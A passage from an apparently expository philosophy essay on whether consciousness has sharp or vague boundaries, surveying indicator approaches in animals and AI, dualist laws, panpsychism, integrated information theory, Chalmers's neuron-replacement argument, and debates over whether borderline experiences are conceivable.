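Birch proposes looking for the same cluster in animals such as bees, then trying to switch it off by masking, which means preventing conscious perception of a stimulus, for example by quickly replacing it with another. Bees can't report whether they consciously perceived the stimulus. But if the mask removed all three abilities together and left simpler learning intact, as he expects it to in humans, this would be evidence both that the mask had worked and that the abilities depend on conscious perception. When he wrote, there was good evidence that bees learn reversals quickly. Bumblebees trained on a cross-shaped pattern of scent also preferred cross-shaped patterns they could see. But he knew of no evidence about masking in bees, and he took no side on whether they have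 experience.

He compares the abilities to the symptoms of a disease. A patient with more of the symptoms is more likely to have the disease, but no number of symptoms amounts to having it. He wants a cluster of abilities because a sceptic can always suggest that an animal exercises any single one unconsciously. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, gives the sceptic some support, noting that people can learn a surprising amount from stimuli they don't consciously perceive.

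Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, use capacities as evidence in a similar way. They assume as a working hypothesis that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, and they draw 14 indicators from several scientific theories. These include a global workspace, monitoring of the system's own perceptions, a model of its own attention, and agency. Some of the theories treat certain indicators as necessary, but Butlin and colleagues claim only that an AI system with more indicators is more likely to be conscious. They don't say how many would be enough. Their 2025 update, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, also uses the indicators as evidence.

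Good evidence of experience in an animal may be poor evidence of it in a machine. Birch and colleagues accept that engineers might build a machine that has unlimited associative learning but lacks the eight hallmarks. They think such a machine would not count against their claim about animals, since it would exist only because conscious beings had designed it.

### Several kinds in the same sample

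If scientists study many beings that clearly have experience to learn what those beings have in common, Chin thinks they will find more than one natural kind. Each kind might support good explanations and predictions, so it would be hard to classify a creature that belongs to only one of them, like the octopus in the earlier example with three candidate properties.

Papineau concludes from a similar problem that there is no fact of the matter. Jesse Prinz thinks that scientists can never discover the answer, and Elizabeth Irvine recommends that they stop using the concept of consciousness. Chin finds all three too pessimistic. He proposes that different groups of scientists may stipulate which kind they mean by "conscious", as long as they choose among the kinds that research has found. Researchers who study anaesthesia might choose one kind, and researchers who compare species another. An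 octopus could then be conscious in one group's sense but not in the other's, without the two groups contradicting each other.

Chin models his view on how biologists use the word "species". Some biologists group organisms by whether they can interbreed and others by ancestry, and the two methods sometimes give different results. Chin argues that biologists may legitimately choose the definition that suits their research, though the patterns of breeding and descent are the same whichever one they choose.

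Chin discusses several objections to settling by definition which beings have experience. David Chalmers holds that there either is or is not something it is like to be a mouse, and that nobody can change this by choosing a definition. Ned Block warns that even after scientists had decided to call the octopus conscious, people could ask the original question in other words, such as whether its so-called consciousness feels like theirs. Chin replies that stipulation is compatible with what people know about their experience from introspection. But people who thought that Papineau's comparison with whale oil left something out will probably say the same about the comparison with species.

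People who believe that experience is a single kind can also question whether finding several kinds in the sample is a problem. Gold rings belong to two natural kinds, gold and metal, but chemists did not have to stipulate that "gold" means gold rather than metal. Gold's atomic structure explains why the particular marks of gold go together, and being a metal does not, since silver is a metal too. Similarly, experience might be whichever kind best explains the differences between conscious and unconscious perception. This reply works if one kind explains them clearly better than the others. If two explain them equally well, its defenders must either say that one of them is experience although nobody can tell which, or accept that we have to choose which one to call "experience".

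### Findings that would favour a single kind

If experience is a single kind, the abilities that depend on it should tend to occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that biologists test 100 species for three abilities and find each ability in 50 of them. If the abilities were unrelated, about 12 or 13 species would have all three, as many would have none, and about 75 would have one or two. If instead 45 species had all three, 45 had none and only 10 had a mixture, something would probably be linking the abilities. If two of the abilities nearly always occurred together but the third occurred in a quite different set of species, that would suggest at least two kinds.

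Related species may share a cluster of abilities only because a common ancestor happened to have them, so it matters whether the cluster evolved more than once. Birch and colleagues think that unlimited associative learning may have evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. If the same abilities came together three times, they are less likely to have done so by accident. But they may occur together because they are useful to the same sorts of animals, or because larger brains improve all of them.

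Changes within one animal are better evidence because they leave most other things the same. Birch and colleagues predict that brain damage that impairs trace conditioning will also impair the other parts of unlimited associative learning to some extent. If damage or masking regularly removed one ability and left the others untouched, that would be more reason to believe in several kinds. So far, many of the relevant studies have tested only one ability. *The diagnostic and prognostic value of auditory statistical learning ability*, for example, reports that minimally conscious patients showed signs of learning patterns in streams of syllables, and that patients with no signs of consciousness did not. Testing whether several abilities disappear together in such patients would be more informative.

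Scientists would also need to find a mechanism that explains the cluster. Birch suggests that it might be a core broadcasting system with some, but not all, features of the human workspace. If every animal with the cluster had this core, and the core explained why the abilities occur together, scientists would have a reason for saying which parts of the human system are unnecessary for experience. Finding the same cluster in octopuses, with the same response to masking, would show that these abilities don't require a cortex.

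However, tests of this sort favour properties defined by what they do. Papineau's silicon double would pass them all, because it has the same abilities as a human and a mask would affect those abilities in the same way. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the chemistry of nerve cells could accept every result and still deny that the double feels anything. To answer this objection, defenders of a single kind have to argue that experience is whatever explains the abilities.

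## The view that experience has a sharp edge of its own

Property dualists think experience is a non-physical property of brains, and perhaps of other physical things. They deny that it is whatever explains a creature's abilities, and think a scientist could explain everything a magpie does without mentioning it. If they are right, the boundary of experience need not match the boundary of any capacity. Along a series of animals, flexible learning could emerge gradually while experience went from definitely absent in one animal to definitely present in the next.

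Most property dualists rely on two arguments. One starts from the claim that zombies are conceivable. The other, from the philosopher Frank Jackson, is about a scientist called Mary, who has always lived in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Dualists conclude that the physical facts leave something out.

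### Laws that link brains to experience

Experience doesn't occur at random, so dualists suppose that basic laws of nature connect it with physical states. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, mentions the law of gravity as a model. Masses always attract each other in our universe, though logic does not require it. Which physical properties the laws of experience involve is a separate question. The laws might link experience to the chemistry of nerve cells, or only to the pattern of causes and effects among the cells.

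Nobody has written down such a law, but the invented rule that experience starts above a broadcasting score of 40 can serve as an example with an exact trigger. The objection to that rule was that nothing explains why experience should start at 40. A dualist can answer that explanations have to stop at the basic laws, and that nobody can explain the strength of gravity either. But the law of gravity applies one number to every object and relates simple quantities such as mass and distance, whereas a law about broadcasting would have to specify exactly what counts as broadcasting in something as large and untidy as a brain.

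The law could instead have a vague trigger, such as "a system has experience if it makes information widely available". Many true generalisations are vague, such as "heavy lorries crack weak bridges", but exact forces determine whether a particular lorry cracks a particular bridge. A basic law has no more exact law beneath it. If it didn't settle whether a frog has experience, nothing else would, and there would be no fact about whether the frog had this extra property. The vagueness would then be in the world, so a dualist who thinks that only language is vague cannot accept such a law.

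Perkins, in *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*, reaches a similar result by a formal argument. He divides the months in which a foetus comes to have experience into picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. Even the fastest nerve impulse travels only about the width of an atom in that time. It is embarrassing to be asked in which picosecond the foetus first had experience, just as it is to be asked in which picosecond a man became bald. Perkins takes this embarrassment as a sign that there are borderline cases of having experience.

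Materialists can accept such cases easily. Francis Crick and Christof Koch once suggested that experience goes with a rhythm of about 40 cycles a second in the brain. If that is what experience is, a foetus with a rhythm of 39.87 cycles has a definite physical property, and the only unclear matter is whether this property counts as experience. According to Perkins, "strong" dualists cannot say this, because they make four claims:

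1. Every physical property is definitely not an experiential one.
2. Every experiential property is definitely not a physical one.
3. Every experiential property is fundamental, meaning that it is one of the basic properties on which all others depend.
4. Every fundamental property is either experiential or physical.

Perkins adds that "fundamental" has no borderline cases, since nobody can describe a series of properties that runs in tiny steps from fundamental to not fundamental. So any property of the foetus that might be a borderline case of an experiential property is either fundamental or not. If it is not fundamental, it is definitely not experiential, by the third claim. If it is fundamental, it is either experiential or physical, and the other three claims together make either answer definite. The foetus therefore never passes through a borderline stage, and there is a first picosecond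 of experience.

The proof assumes that it is never vague whether something has a given property, only what to call the property. A dualist who accepts vague laws would reject this assumption, though Perkins defends it on general grounds. He also describes a "weak" dualism on which it can be vague whether certain physical properties are experiential. This allows a foetus to be a borderline case of having experience, but it weakens dualism's central claim, because it is then not definitely true that those properties differ from experience.

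### Goff's argument for panpsychism

In 2013 the philosopher Philip Goff argued that property dualists who think vagueness lies in language should become panpsychists. His first premise is that these dualists must claim full insight into what experience is. For comparison, someone who thinks of a sphere as a thing whose surface is everywhere the same distance from its centre understands what it is to be a sphere, but someone who thinks of that property only as "David's favourite property" does not. If people's concept of experience were like "David's favourite property", materialists such as Papineau could explain why zombies seem conceivable, and Mary might only have found a new way to think about a fact she already knew. The zombie and Mary arguments for dualism therefore need a concept that reveals the nature of experience.

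Goff's other premise is the idea behind supervaluationism, that a word is vague because speakers have not chosen among several exact meanings. He reasons that anyone with full insight into what a vague word ascribes should be able to find these meanings by reflection. He can find none for "has experience". One could list ever higher levels of cognitive sophistication, but a dualist has to deny that experience consists in any such level. So for the dualist, it can never be vague whether something has experience.

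He then imagines God turning Lot's wife into a pillar of salt, as in the biblical story, by adjusting one particle at a time. Common sense holds that she has experience at the start and that the salt has none at the end. If there are no borderline cases, adjusting a single particle must have ended her experience, and a basic law of nature must distinguish between two arrangements that differ only by that adjustment. Goff compares this to discovering that a blue balloon turns pink whenever it contains 42, 38 and 20 per cent of three kinds of elastic and has a certain thickness and diameter, exact to a tiny fraction of a millimetre. Nobody would accept this as a basic law, and we would look for simpler laws that explain it. Goff thinks dualists should instead give up the common-sense view and accept that the salt has experience too. The same reasoning applies to a rabbit turned into a table,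 and to large objects in general.

The argument from arbitrariness does not clearly apply to single particles, because a law that required at least four particles would be far less arbitrary than one that required an exact arrangement of billions. Goff's panpsychism therefore implies that every large collection of particles has experience, but that a lone electron may not. By contrast, Galen Strawson and some other panpsychists attribute experience to the basic constituents of matter but are reluctant to attribute it to rocks.

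Schwitzgebel objects to the premise about full insight. Introspection is fallible and does not reveal the processes that underlie experience, so most naturalists would deny that attending to a toothache reveals everything about what experience is. He also doubts that insight into a thing's nature has to include insight into its borderline cases. A person might know that the essence of gold is to have 79 protons and still not know whether an atom counts as gold while it is fusing with another, or when its protons are held slightly too far apart.

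The example of gold may not damage Goff's argument much. Someone who knows what gold is can at least begin to propose exact rules, such as a maximum distance between protons, and Goff's complaint is that nobody can propose even one for experience. The doubt about introspection is more serious, but it counts against dualism as much as against Goff, who is addressing people who already claim full insight into experience. Dualists who cannot believe in conscious salt can either give up the premise about language, by accepting epistemicism or vagueness in the world, or accept the strangely exact law. The argument gives readers who never claimed full insight no reason to become panpsychists.

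### Tye's sharp ingredient

Michael Tye once thought experience has borderline cases, but his 2021 book begins with a paradox about them. Like Schwitzgebel, he argues that experience must have borderline cases if it rests on something physical. But like Antony and Simon, he also thinks nobody can conceive of such a case, which he takes as evidence that there are none.

Schwitzgebel explains Tye's solution in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). Tye divides experience into two ingredients. One, which he calls consciousness*, is basic, either present or absent, and found in all matter, down to the quarks inside protons and neutrons. A quark is conscious* but has no experience, because it represents nothing. A creature has an experience when one of its inner states is conscious* and also represents something in a way that makes the information available to guide what the creature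 does and thinks. Representation and availability can both be vague.

In a comment on the post, Tye argues that the ingredient has to be everywhere. He thinks it must be physical, but the physical properties of complex things allow borderline cases, so a sharp physical ingredient must already be present at the most basic level. On his account, physicists don't mention it because they describe how particles behave, using properties such as charge and spin, rather than what particles are like in themselves. A brain state can acquire the ingredient from its particles if they are arranged in the right way, much as a play can be elegant because its acts are elegant and fit together well. A rock does not acquire it because its particles are not arranged in the right way. Tye concludes that honeybees have experience and box jellyfish do not.

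It is less clear what Tye should conclude about a creature between the two. In the book, he rejects the claim that borderline states of experience are impossible. In his comment, he says that such states are borderline only in *what* the creature experiences. For example, a feeling of pressure may be on the border of pain, but it is definitely a feeling. If this is the only kind of borderline case, there must be an exact point at which a slightly more available representation acquires the ingredient, and that seems as arbitrary as the boundaries he wanted to avoid. If there is sometimes no fact about whether a creature feels anything at all, he has accepted the cases he said nobody could conceive. Schwitzgebel points out that consciousness* does not make them easier to conceive. A materialist who can accept them may as well do so without adding an unobserved property to quarks.

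In another comment, P.D. Magnus asks what would happen if some particles lacked the ingredient. He imagines a box of such particles from deep space spilling on him, and the particles changing places with electrons in his body. One or two could hardly end his experience, but it is unclear whether a thousand would, or 10²³. Schwitzgebel suggests two replies for Tye, that a single conscious* particle is enough or that the two sorts of particle repel each other, but he finds both inelegant. So even a sharp ingredient may not give the whole a sharp boundary, unless all the particles have it.

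### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, sets its exact boundary by calculating a quantity called Φ (phi). Φ measures how much a system as a whole constrains its own past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately. Roughly, a theorist calculates it by dividing the system in the way that makes the least difference and working out how much of that constraint is lost. A heap of sand loses almost none, and a system whose signals run in only one direction, with no feedback, has a Φ of zero.

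Many overlapping sets of units in one brain may have some Φ. Under the theory, only the set with the highest Φ among those that overlap has experience. Suppose three units, A, B and C, are connected, and someone gradually strengthens the link to C.

| Set of units | Φ with a weak link to C | Φ with a strong link to C |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A, B and C | 0.8 | 1.3 |

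When the link is weak, A and B together have an experience and the set of three has none. Once the link is strong enough to raise the Φ of the three above 1.2, the three together have an experience and the pair no longer does. Φ comes in degrees, but one value is either higher than another or it isn't, so the theory always gives a definite answer except in exact ties. The same rule implies that two people in conversation don't form a third mind, because each brain on its own has a higher Φ than the pair. A panpsychist can also use the rule to determine which combinations of particles have experience of their own.

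According to the theory, nobody has to decide which cells belong to a brain, even if that is vague. The comparison covers every set of units, at every level of detail, and the highest value determines the boundary. In practice, nobody can carry out this comparison for a brain. One tiny roundworm species has 302 nerve cells, which gives 2³⁰² sets of cells to consider, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Scientists could at best estimate where the boundary is, although it would be exact.

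### Experience without any capacities

According to integrated information theory, two simple units that affect each other may be enough for a minimal experience, even though they cannot learn, pay attention or monitor themselves. Goff's pillar of salt cannot do any of these things either. If either view is right, the number of capacities a being needs in order to have any experience is definite, namely zero.

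According to integrated information theory, having every capacity might not be enough for experience. Its defenders accept that a machine without feedback could behave just like a human being and have no experience, because its Φ would be zero. On this view, capacities are neither necessary nor sufficient for experience, and a biologist can learn about experience by counting them only if they happen to go with a high Φ.

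These theories make the boundary exact by moving it away from the cases that people disagree about. Goff's panpsychism implies that a live prawn on a hot plate has experience, but also that the hot plate does. A cook would presumably want to know whether the prawn feels pain. If feeling pain requires something like evaluating an injury and being ready to avoid it, the answer again depends on capacities without sharp boundaries. On Tye's theory, consciousness* requires no capacities, but experience requires representations that can guide action, so the number isn't zero. For a dualist, the number depends on what the basic laws specify, so it could be anything.

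### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Papineau holds that there is no fact about whether a silicon double of a human being is in pain. Chalmers argues that the double has exactly the same experiences as the human, because experience depends only on a brain's organisation, not its material. To refute the claim that a silicon copy of himself, called Robot, has no experience, he supposes that it is true and then describes a series of brains that leads from his own to Robot's.

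In the first step, a chip replaces a single neuron. Tiny devices convert the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and convert the chip's output back. A second chip then replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips exchange digital signals directly. This continues until no neurons are left. Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so behaviour never changes. Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms, a shouting crowd and a throbbing headache. He then imagines Robot, the version of him with only chips, in the same seat, cheering and complaining in the same way but feeling nothing. If so, experience either disappears suddenly or fades somewhere along the series.

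Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that experience would disappear suddenly as neurons are replaced with chips. Replacing one neuron would end a whole field of rich experience, and someone could turn the experience on and off by swapping the neuron and its chip. Any particular point, such as 50 or 25 per cent neurons, would be arbitrary, and if engineers replaced the neuron bit by bit, replacing a few molecules would end the experience. The laws of nature would also have to contain a jump unlike any in the known basic laws. Chalmers points out that even physical systems that change dramatically after a small disturbance pass through intermediate states.

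*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) discusses a model by Sebastián and Martínez of how such a change might work for experience. The vividness *H* of a person's experience changes at the rate *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵, where *L* depends on the number of active neurons. As long as *L* is at least −0.25, vividness can stay at a steady level of about 0.71 or more. If *L* falls any lower, the only steady level is zero, so losing one more neuron at that point makes the experience die away. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think vividness follows this equation, and that *H* still falls continuously to zero. The model therefore describes a fade, though possibly a quick one.

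To test the idea of fading, Chalmers describes Joe, who is halfway along the series. Joe might see faded pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hear a distant rumble instead of a roar and feel only a slight twinge in his head. Joe still says that the uniforms are vivid and complains about the noise, because his brain has the same organisation as Chalmers's. He may believe what he says. So Joe is rational and has experience, but is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and can never find out. Robot's mistakes would be less puzzling, since Robot would have no conscious subject to be mistaken. Chalmers concludes that Robot probably does have experience, though he presents this as an argument from plausibility rather than a proof.

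The argument does not show where experience begins in nature, because every brain in the series has the same organisation. But Chalmers's objection to sudden jumps also counts against a basic law that ties experience to an exact level of organisation. As Mogensen notes, Chalmers finds it odd to suppose that a system with *n* elements could not be conscious but one with *n* + 1 could. Chalmers also doubts that there are borderline cases, which helps explain why his reasoning about simple animals leads him to suggest that even a thermostat might have experience.

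Integrated information theory has trouble with the series too. Its defenders generally think that conventional digital computers have almost no experience, however they behave. If this is also true of Robot's chips, the whole brain must stop having the highest Φ at some exact step, and Joe's experience of the game would end there while he went on cheering. Goff's panpsychism avoids that result because, on his view, a large collection of chips has some experience anyway, but it doesn't follow that Robot sees bright red.

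### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen thinks someone can deny that Robot has experience without accepting either that experience disappears suddenly or that Joe makes strange mistakes. He considers a biological theory on which each experience is a certain pattern of activity in the brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because it is vague how much of a brain must be made of nerve cells.

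He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some stage there is no fact about whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience of the game, but he definitely doesn't have a fainter one instead. If vague sentences can lack a truth value, it is also not true of any step that experience was present before it and absent after it. Joe may still insist that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen replies that Chalmers's evidence about how well people know their own experience comes only from beings who definitely have experiences.

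A further difficulty arises if the chips first replace only the neurons that carry visual information. It seems that Joe would then hear the crowd normally and see nothing, while saying that he sees everything, which is the kind of mistake that Chalmers finds incredible. To avoid this, Mogensen relies on holism, the view that activity in one part of the brain gives rise to experience only as part of an overall pattern. If the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe has the whole experience, including sight. If it doesn't, he has no experience. If there is no fact about whether it does, there is no fact about any part of his experience. People who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex differ from Joe because their overall pattern lacks visual information, which his chips still supply.

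Mogensen admits that holism is controversial. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, for example, thinks that local activity at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience. Mogensen answers that Lamme's theory also weakens Chalmers's argument, because people might be unable to report experiences that depend only on local activity. Chalmers accepts a form of holism, but someone who rejects it for reasons that leave introspection reliable can still use the argument about Joe's sight.

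The reply also requires borderline cases of experience, which Chalmers doubts. Mogensen thinks that ruling them out comes close to assuming that biological theories are false, since "brain activity" is plainly vague. But epistemicists believe that even "brain activity" has an exact hidden boundary, so for them experience ends at a particular neuron. To make this easier to accept, Mogensen imagines writing a sentence about Teru's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing less hard each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no sentence left. Similarly, the brain state that carries an experience could degrade while the scene it presents stays vivid to the end.

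This defence suits people who identify experience with brain activity. For them, experience ends where brain activity ends, so they need no further law to set the boundary. A property dualist who thinks that experience requires neurons does need such a law, and it must be exact to a single cell. The comparison with faint handwriting does not explain why nature should contain a law like that.

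## Whether a half-present experience would have to be imaginable

We can picture a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, but it seems impossible to picture a creature that neither clearly has an experience nor clearly lacks one. If we try to imagine a snail as such a creature, we imagine it having either a faint feeling, perhaps of damp, or no feeling at all, and a faint feeling is already a feeling. The review of Tye's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares experience to a light, which is definitely on even when it is dim. Even people who believe in borderline cases find this intuitive. Chin quotes Papineau describing the same intuition about the light, though Papineau rejects it.

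The intuition is at least as strong in the first person. As a patient goes under anaesthetic, the surgeon's voice grows fainter, the ceiling blurs, and eventually she feels nothing. It seems that at each moment she either feels something or doesn't, and that if she feels even a trace of something, she is still having an experience.

Part of the appeal of this thought comes from logic. But the sentence "Either she feels something or she does not" does not commit anyone to an exact last moment of experience, since supervaluationists accept it for every moment and still believe in borderline cases. The rest of the appeal comes from the conviction that there could be no middle state from her own point of view. She can't check this, because if there are borderline moments, it is not definite during them that she has a point of view at all, and they leave her no definite experience to remember.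 Her conviction comes from imagining the process while she is wide awake, so it is only as reliable as her imagination is about such states.

### Antony's missing series

The philosopher Michael Antony turns the intuition into an argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). He sets out four necessary conditions for conceiving of borderline cases of anything, claims that the concept of a conscious state fails some of them, and extends the conclusion to conscious creatures. Schwitzgebel reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

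1. Someone who has mastered a vague concept can conceive of clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases.
2. To conceive of the borderline cases, they must be able to represent a series that runs from clear non-cases to clear cases, in which some part or property changes gradually. For baldness, this is the amount of hair.
3. Nothing does for "conscious state" what hair does for "bald".
4. So nobody can conceive of a borderline conscious state, and the concept is sharp.

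The argument depends mainly on the third step. Some candidates for the changing property, such as having a point of view, already imply experience, so they can't be present in small amounts at the unconscious end of the series. Other candidates are physical or functional, such as how widely a brain broadcasts a signal, and can change gradually, but Antony thinks they are not part of the concept of experience. A materialist and a dualist share that concept although they disagree about whether experience is a physical property. If someone lines up a hundred brains by how widely they broadcast a signal, we need a theory to conclude that the series also runs from no experience to experience.

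Simon agrees with the conclusion but thinks the argument has gaps. A person might think the concept of a conscious being includes functional complexity and still find zombies conceivable, since complexity could be necessary for experience without being sufficient. A series of increasingly complex creatures would then meet the requirement. He also thinks the requirement is hard to state. If the series can use any property that all the cases share, the requirement is too easy to meet, because they all share the property of existing. If the changing property has to explain why each case falls where it does, the requirement may be too strict. Simon cites Berit Brogaard's objection that even "bald" would fail it.

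In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Antony (2006) argues that if the concept of experience is sharp, and correctly so, then common versions of the identity theory (experience is a physical property), functionalism (experience is a matter of what states do) and dualism are false. These versions tie experience to complex physical or functional properties, such as the rhythm of about 40 cycles a second that Crick and Koch suggested. That rhythm has borderline cases, so if experience has none, the two can't be the same property.

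The words "and also correct" matter in this conditional because a concept can be sharp while the thing it refers to is not, and the 2008 argument concerns only the concept. Someone with good evidence for one of the theories could therefore accept the conditional and conclude that the concept is mistaken about experience. Antony allows that people's concept might change as they learn more, as the concept of life has. People in 1750 would not have recognised viruses as borderline cases of living things, and now they do. Schwitzgebel concludes from this that he and Antony need not fundamentally disagree.

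### Simon's positive descriptions

Simon starts from the idea that competent speakers can in principle be sensitive to the vagueness of their words. Someone who learns that Al is 5 feet 10 inches tall, in a roomful of ordinary European men, can see why he is a borderline case of "tall". Similarly, "earns about $200,000 a year" can show that someone is a borderline case of "rich" in some settings, and a sample of reddish orange can show a borderline case of "orange". Simon calls these positive characterisations. They must show that the case is borderline rather than just state it, so "borderline tall man" doesn't count. His Positive Characterization Thesis is that every borderline case of every predicate has a positive characterisation.

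His other main premise is that zombies are conceivable. He takes this to mean that no amount of physical information, even combined with perfect command of the language, would let anyone rule out that everything is definitely a zombie. Suppose that some physical description of a snail's nervous system showed it to be a borderline case of having experience. Anyone who knew that description could infer that the snail was not definitely a zombie. By the premise about zombies, nobody can infer this, so no physical description shows that the snail is a borderline case. The same goes for physical descriptions of a patient in a vegetative state, or of a signal that just about reaches enough of the brain to count as broadcast.

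Descriptions that mention experience might do better, but Simon finds something wrong with each one he considers. Some only say that the case is borderline. Others move the problem elsewhere. For example, "a creature that definitely feels either pain or nothing, though it is vague whether it feels pain" requires a further description that shows how pain could be borderline in this way. Still others describe situations in which people are unsure, such as *dormiveglia*, the Italian word for being between sleep and waking, but these situations could have an exact cut-off that nobody can locate. Simon admits that he has no general principle to exclude every description of this kind, so this part of the argument depends on rejecting them one by one.

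Simon uses the conceivability of zombies only to draw a conclusion about what competent speakers could tell from a description. He doesn't infer from it that zombies are possible, as dualists usually do, so materialists can't answer him just by saying that zombies are conceivable but impossible. They have to deny that zombies are conceivable, find a description he has missed, or reject the Positive Characterization Thesis.

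The argument depends mostly on this thesis, which Simon supports largely by showing that it fits ordinary words. But he also says that "phenomenally conscious" is extraordinary, because so little in its meaning connects it to physical descriptions. If so, words like "tall", "rich" and "orange" are a weak guide to how it behaves. Speakers can recognise borderline tall people because they know that being tall depends on height, but they don't know what having experience depends on, so they might fail to recognise borderline cases of it even if there are many.

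Simon's conclusion that "phenomenally conscious" has no vague boundary is also compatible with Papineau's view that nothing settles which brain property the phrase refers to. Simon distinguishes vagueness from other kinds of indeterminacy, including kinds that ordinary speakers could never detect, and he leaves open that the phrase is indeterminate in one of these other ways. If he and Papineau are both right, there is still no fact about whether the silicon double has experience.

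### An impossible request

Schwitzgebel accepts that borderline experience seems unimaginable, but thinks that trying to imagine it is self-contradictory. Suppose people try to imagine what it is like to be a snail. If the snail is a borderline case, there is not definitely anything it is like to be one, so any definite feeling they imagine is the wrong one. He compares them to someone who won't believe that a shade is borderline green until it matches a sample of definite green. Similarly, someone who looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only definitely bald people would see no borderline cases, but would be wrong to conclude that the crowd contained none.

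Schwitzgebel also compares borderline experiences to imaginary numbers. The mathematics of *i*, the number whose square is −1, contains no contradiction, and physicists use such numbers to state laws. A schoolchild might still object that there can't be such a number, because it has no place on the number line and nobody can count 3*i* sheep. But picturing sheep is a bad way to understand 3*i*, even though it works well for 3. Schwitzgebel thinks that imagining a state from the inside is likewise a bad way to understand borderline experiences, though it works well for definite ones. The description of a borderline experience contains no contradiction, unlike that of a four-sided triangle.

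The comparison helps only up to a point. The child who gives up on picturing sheep can learn rules instead, such as how to multiply 3*i* by itself to get −9. Borderline experience has no comparable rules, and Schwitzgebel admits that he says little about what it is, except that it lies between the clear cases.

Schwitzgebel's point weakens the intuition as evidence. If he is right, people would fail to imagine a borderline experience whether or not any existed, so their failure supports neither side. Someone who thought both sides equally likely before trying to imagine the snail's state should still think so afterwards.

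Antony anticipates a similar reply, that people can't conceive of borderline states because they can't introspect them. He answers that this doesn't show that the boundary is vague. That is true, but Schwitzgebel doesn't claim that it does. He believes in borderline cases because experience probably has a graded basis. He also points out that Antony goes on to ask what states near the boundary are like, a request that Schwitzgebel considers self-contradictory.

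Schwitzgebel adds that if mastering a vague concept does require a grasp of its borderline cases, people may not have mastered the concept of experience. In 1500, people might have thought that lead shades into gold by degrees and that a thing is either alive or not. The truth turned out to be closer to the reverse, but their words still referred to gold and to living things.

This further answer matters more against Simon, because he asks for a description that would show competent speakers why the snail is a borderline case, not for an account of how it feels to be the snail. His request is not self-contradictory. Schwitzgebel replies that we may lack such a description only because our present concepts are limited. This reply is reasonable if there are independent grounds for believing in borderline cases. Someone who doubts those grounds will find it less satisfying, because they would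 have to accept cases that nobody can yet describe in the usual way.

Another objection is that no definite experience seems closer than any other to being no experience, whereas of two bald men, the one with slightly more hair is closer to being a borderline case. Schwitzgebel answers that "vehicle" behaves the same way. Cars, buses and bicycles all seem to be equally good examples of vehicles, but a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline one. This example answers the objection. He also suggests that less vivid or less accessible experiences might be closer to the boundary, though he prefers not to rely on this, and an opponent would say that a very faint experience is still definitely an experience.

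### Borderline cases that nobody could know about

Geoffrey Hall, in *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2023), objects that these arguments assume borderline cases must be knowable. He offers a proof that some are unknowable, relying on two claims about vagueness.

On one view, nobody can know the answer to a borderline question. The University of Leeds post *A puzzle about fuzzy boundaries* gives the example of someone who writes a blog post while neglecting more urgent tasks, which may be a borderline case of procrastinating. If so, nobody can know whether he is procrastinating. According to the post, much of the literature on vagueness accepts this view.

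The other claim is that higher-order vagueness exists, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as normal for vague words. For some men, for example, it is unclear whether they are bald or only borderline bald.

One can derive the conclusion from these two claims as follows.

1. Assume that whenever something is a borderline case, somebody could know that it is.
2. Let Bob be a man for whom it is borderline whether he is borderline bald. By the assumption, somebody could know this about him. Call her Ann.
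3. Since it is borderline whether Bob is borderline bald, nobody could know that he is.
4. But if he were borderline bald, then by the assumption somebody could know it. So he isn't borderline bald.
5. Ann can follow this reasoning, so she could know that Bob isn't borderline bald.
6. But nobody could know that either, because it is borderline whether he is.

The assumption leads to a contradiction, so some borderline cases are unknowable. (The fifth step supposes that Ann could know the assumption, which she could if it were a general truth about what vagueness is.) To avoid this conclusion, one would have to deny either that borderline status blocks knowledge or that there is higher-order vagueness.

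Simon says that ordinary speakers may not know which cases are borderline, since they may not know the rules for using their own words. But he suggests that fully competent speakers, who know all the rules, could tell if certain attitudes are appropriate only to borderline cases. The derivation is a problem for that suggestion because it doesn't depend on ordinary ignorance and works even if Ann is fully competent.

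Antony and Simon could fall back on a weaker principle, that every vague word has some borderline cases that speakers can recognise. The derivation doesn't refute this. In a long row of men with more and more hair, people can easily recognise the ones in the middle as borderline. The unknowable cases are further out, where it becomes unclear whether a man is borderline at all. "Conscious" would still be unusual in having no recognisable borderline cases, even in the middle. But the weaker principle needs its own defence. If some borderline cases are unknowable, perhaps all of a word's borderline cases could be, especially if people don't know what determines whether the word applies.

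### Counting subjects

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, extend the reply about imagination to the number of conscious subjects, which they argue need not always be a definite whole number. By a subject they mean a bundle of experiences that occur together. In an example they borrow, Marcel sips tea with cake crumbs in it. He feels the warmth, tastes the cake and remembers his days in Combray all at once, so there is one subject.

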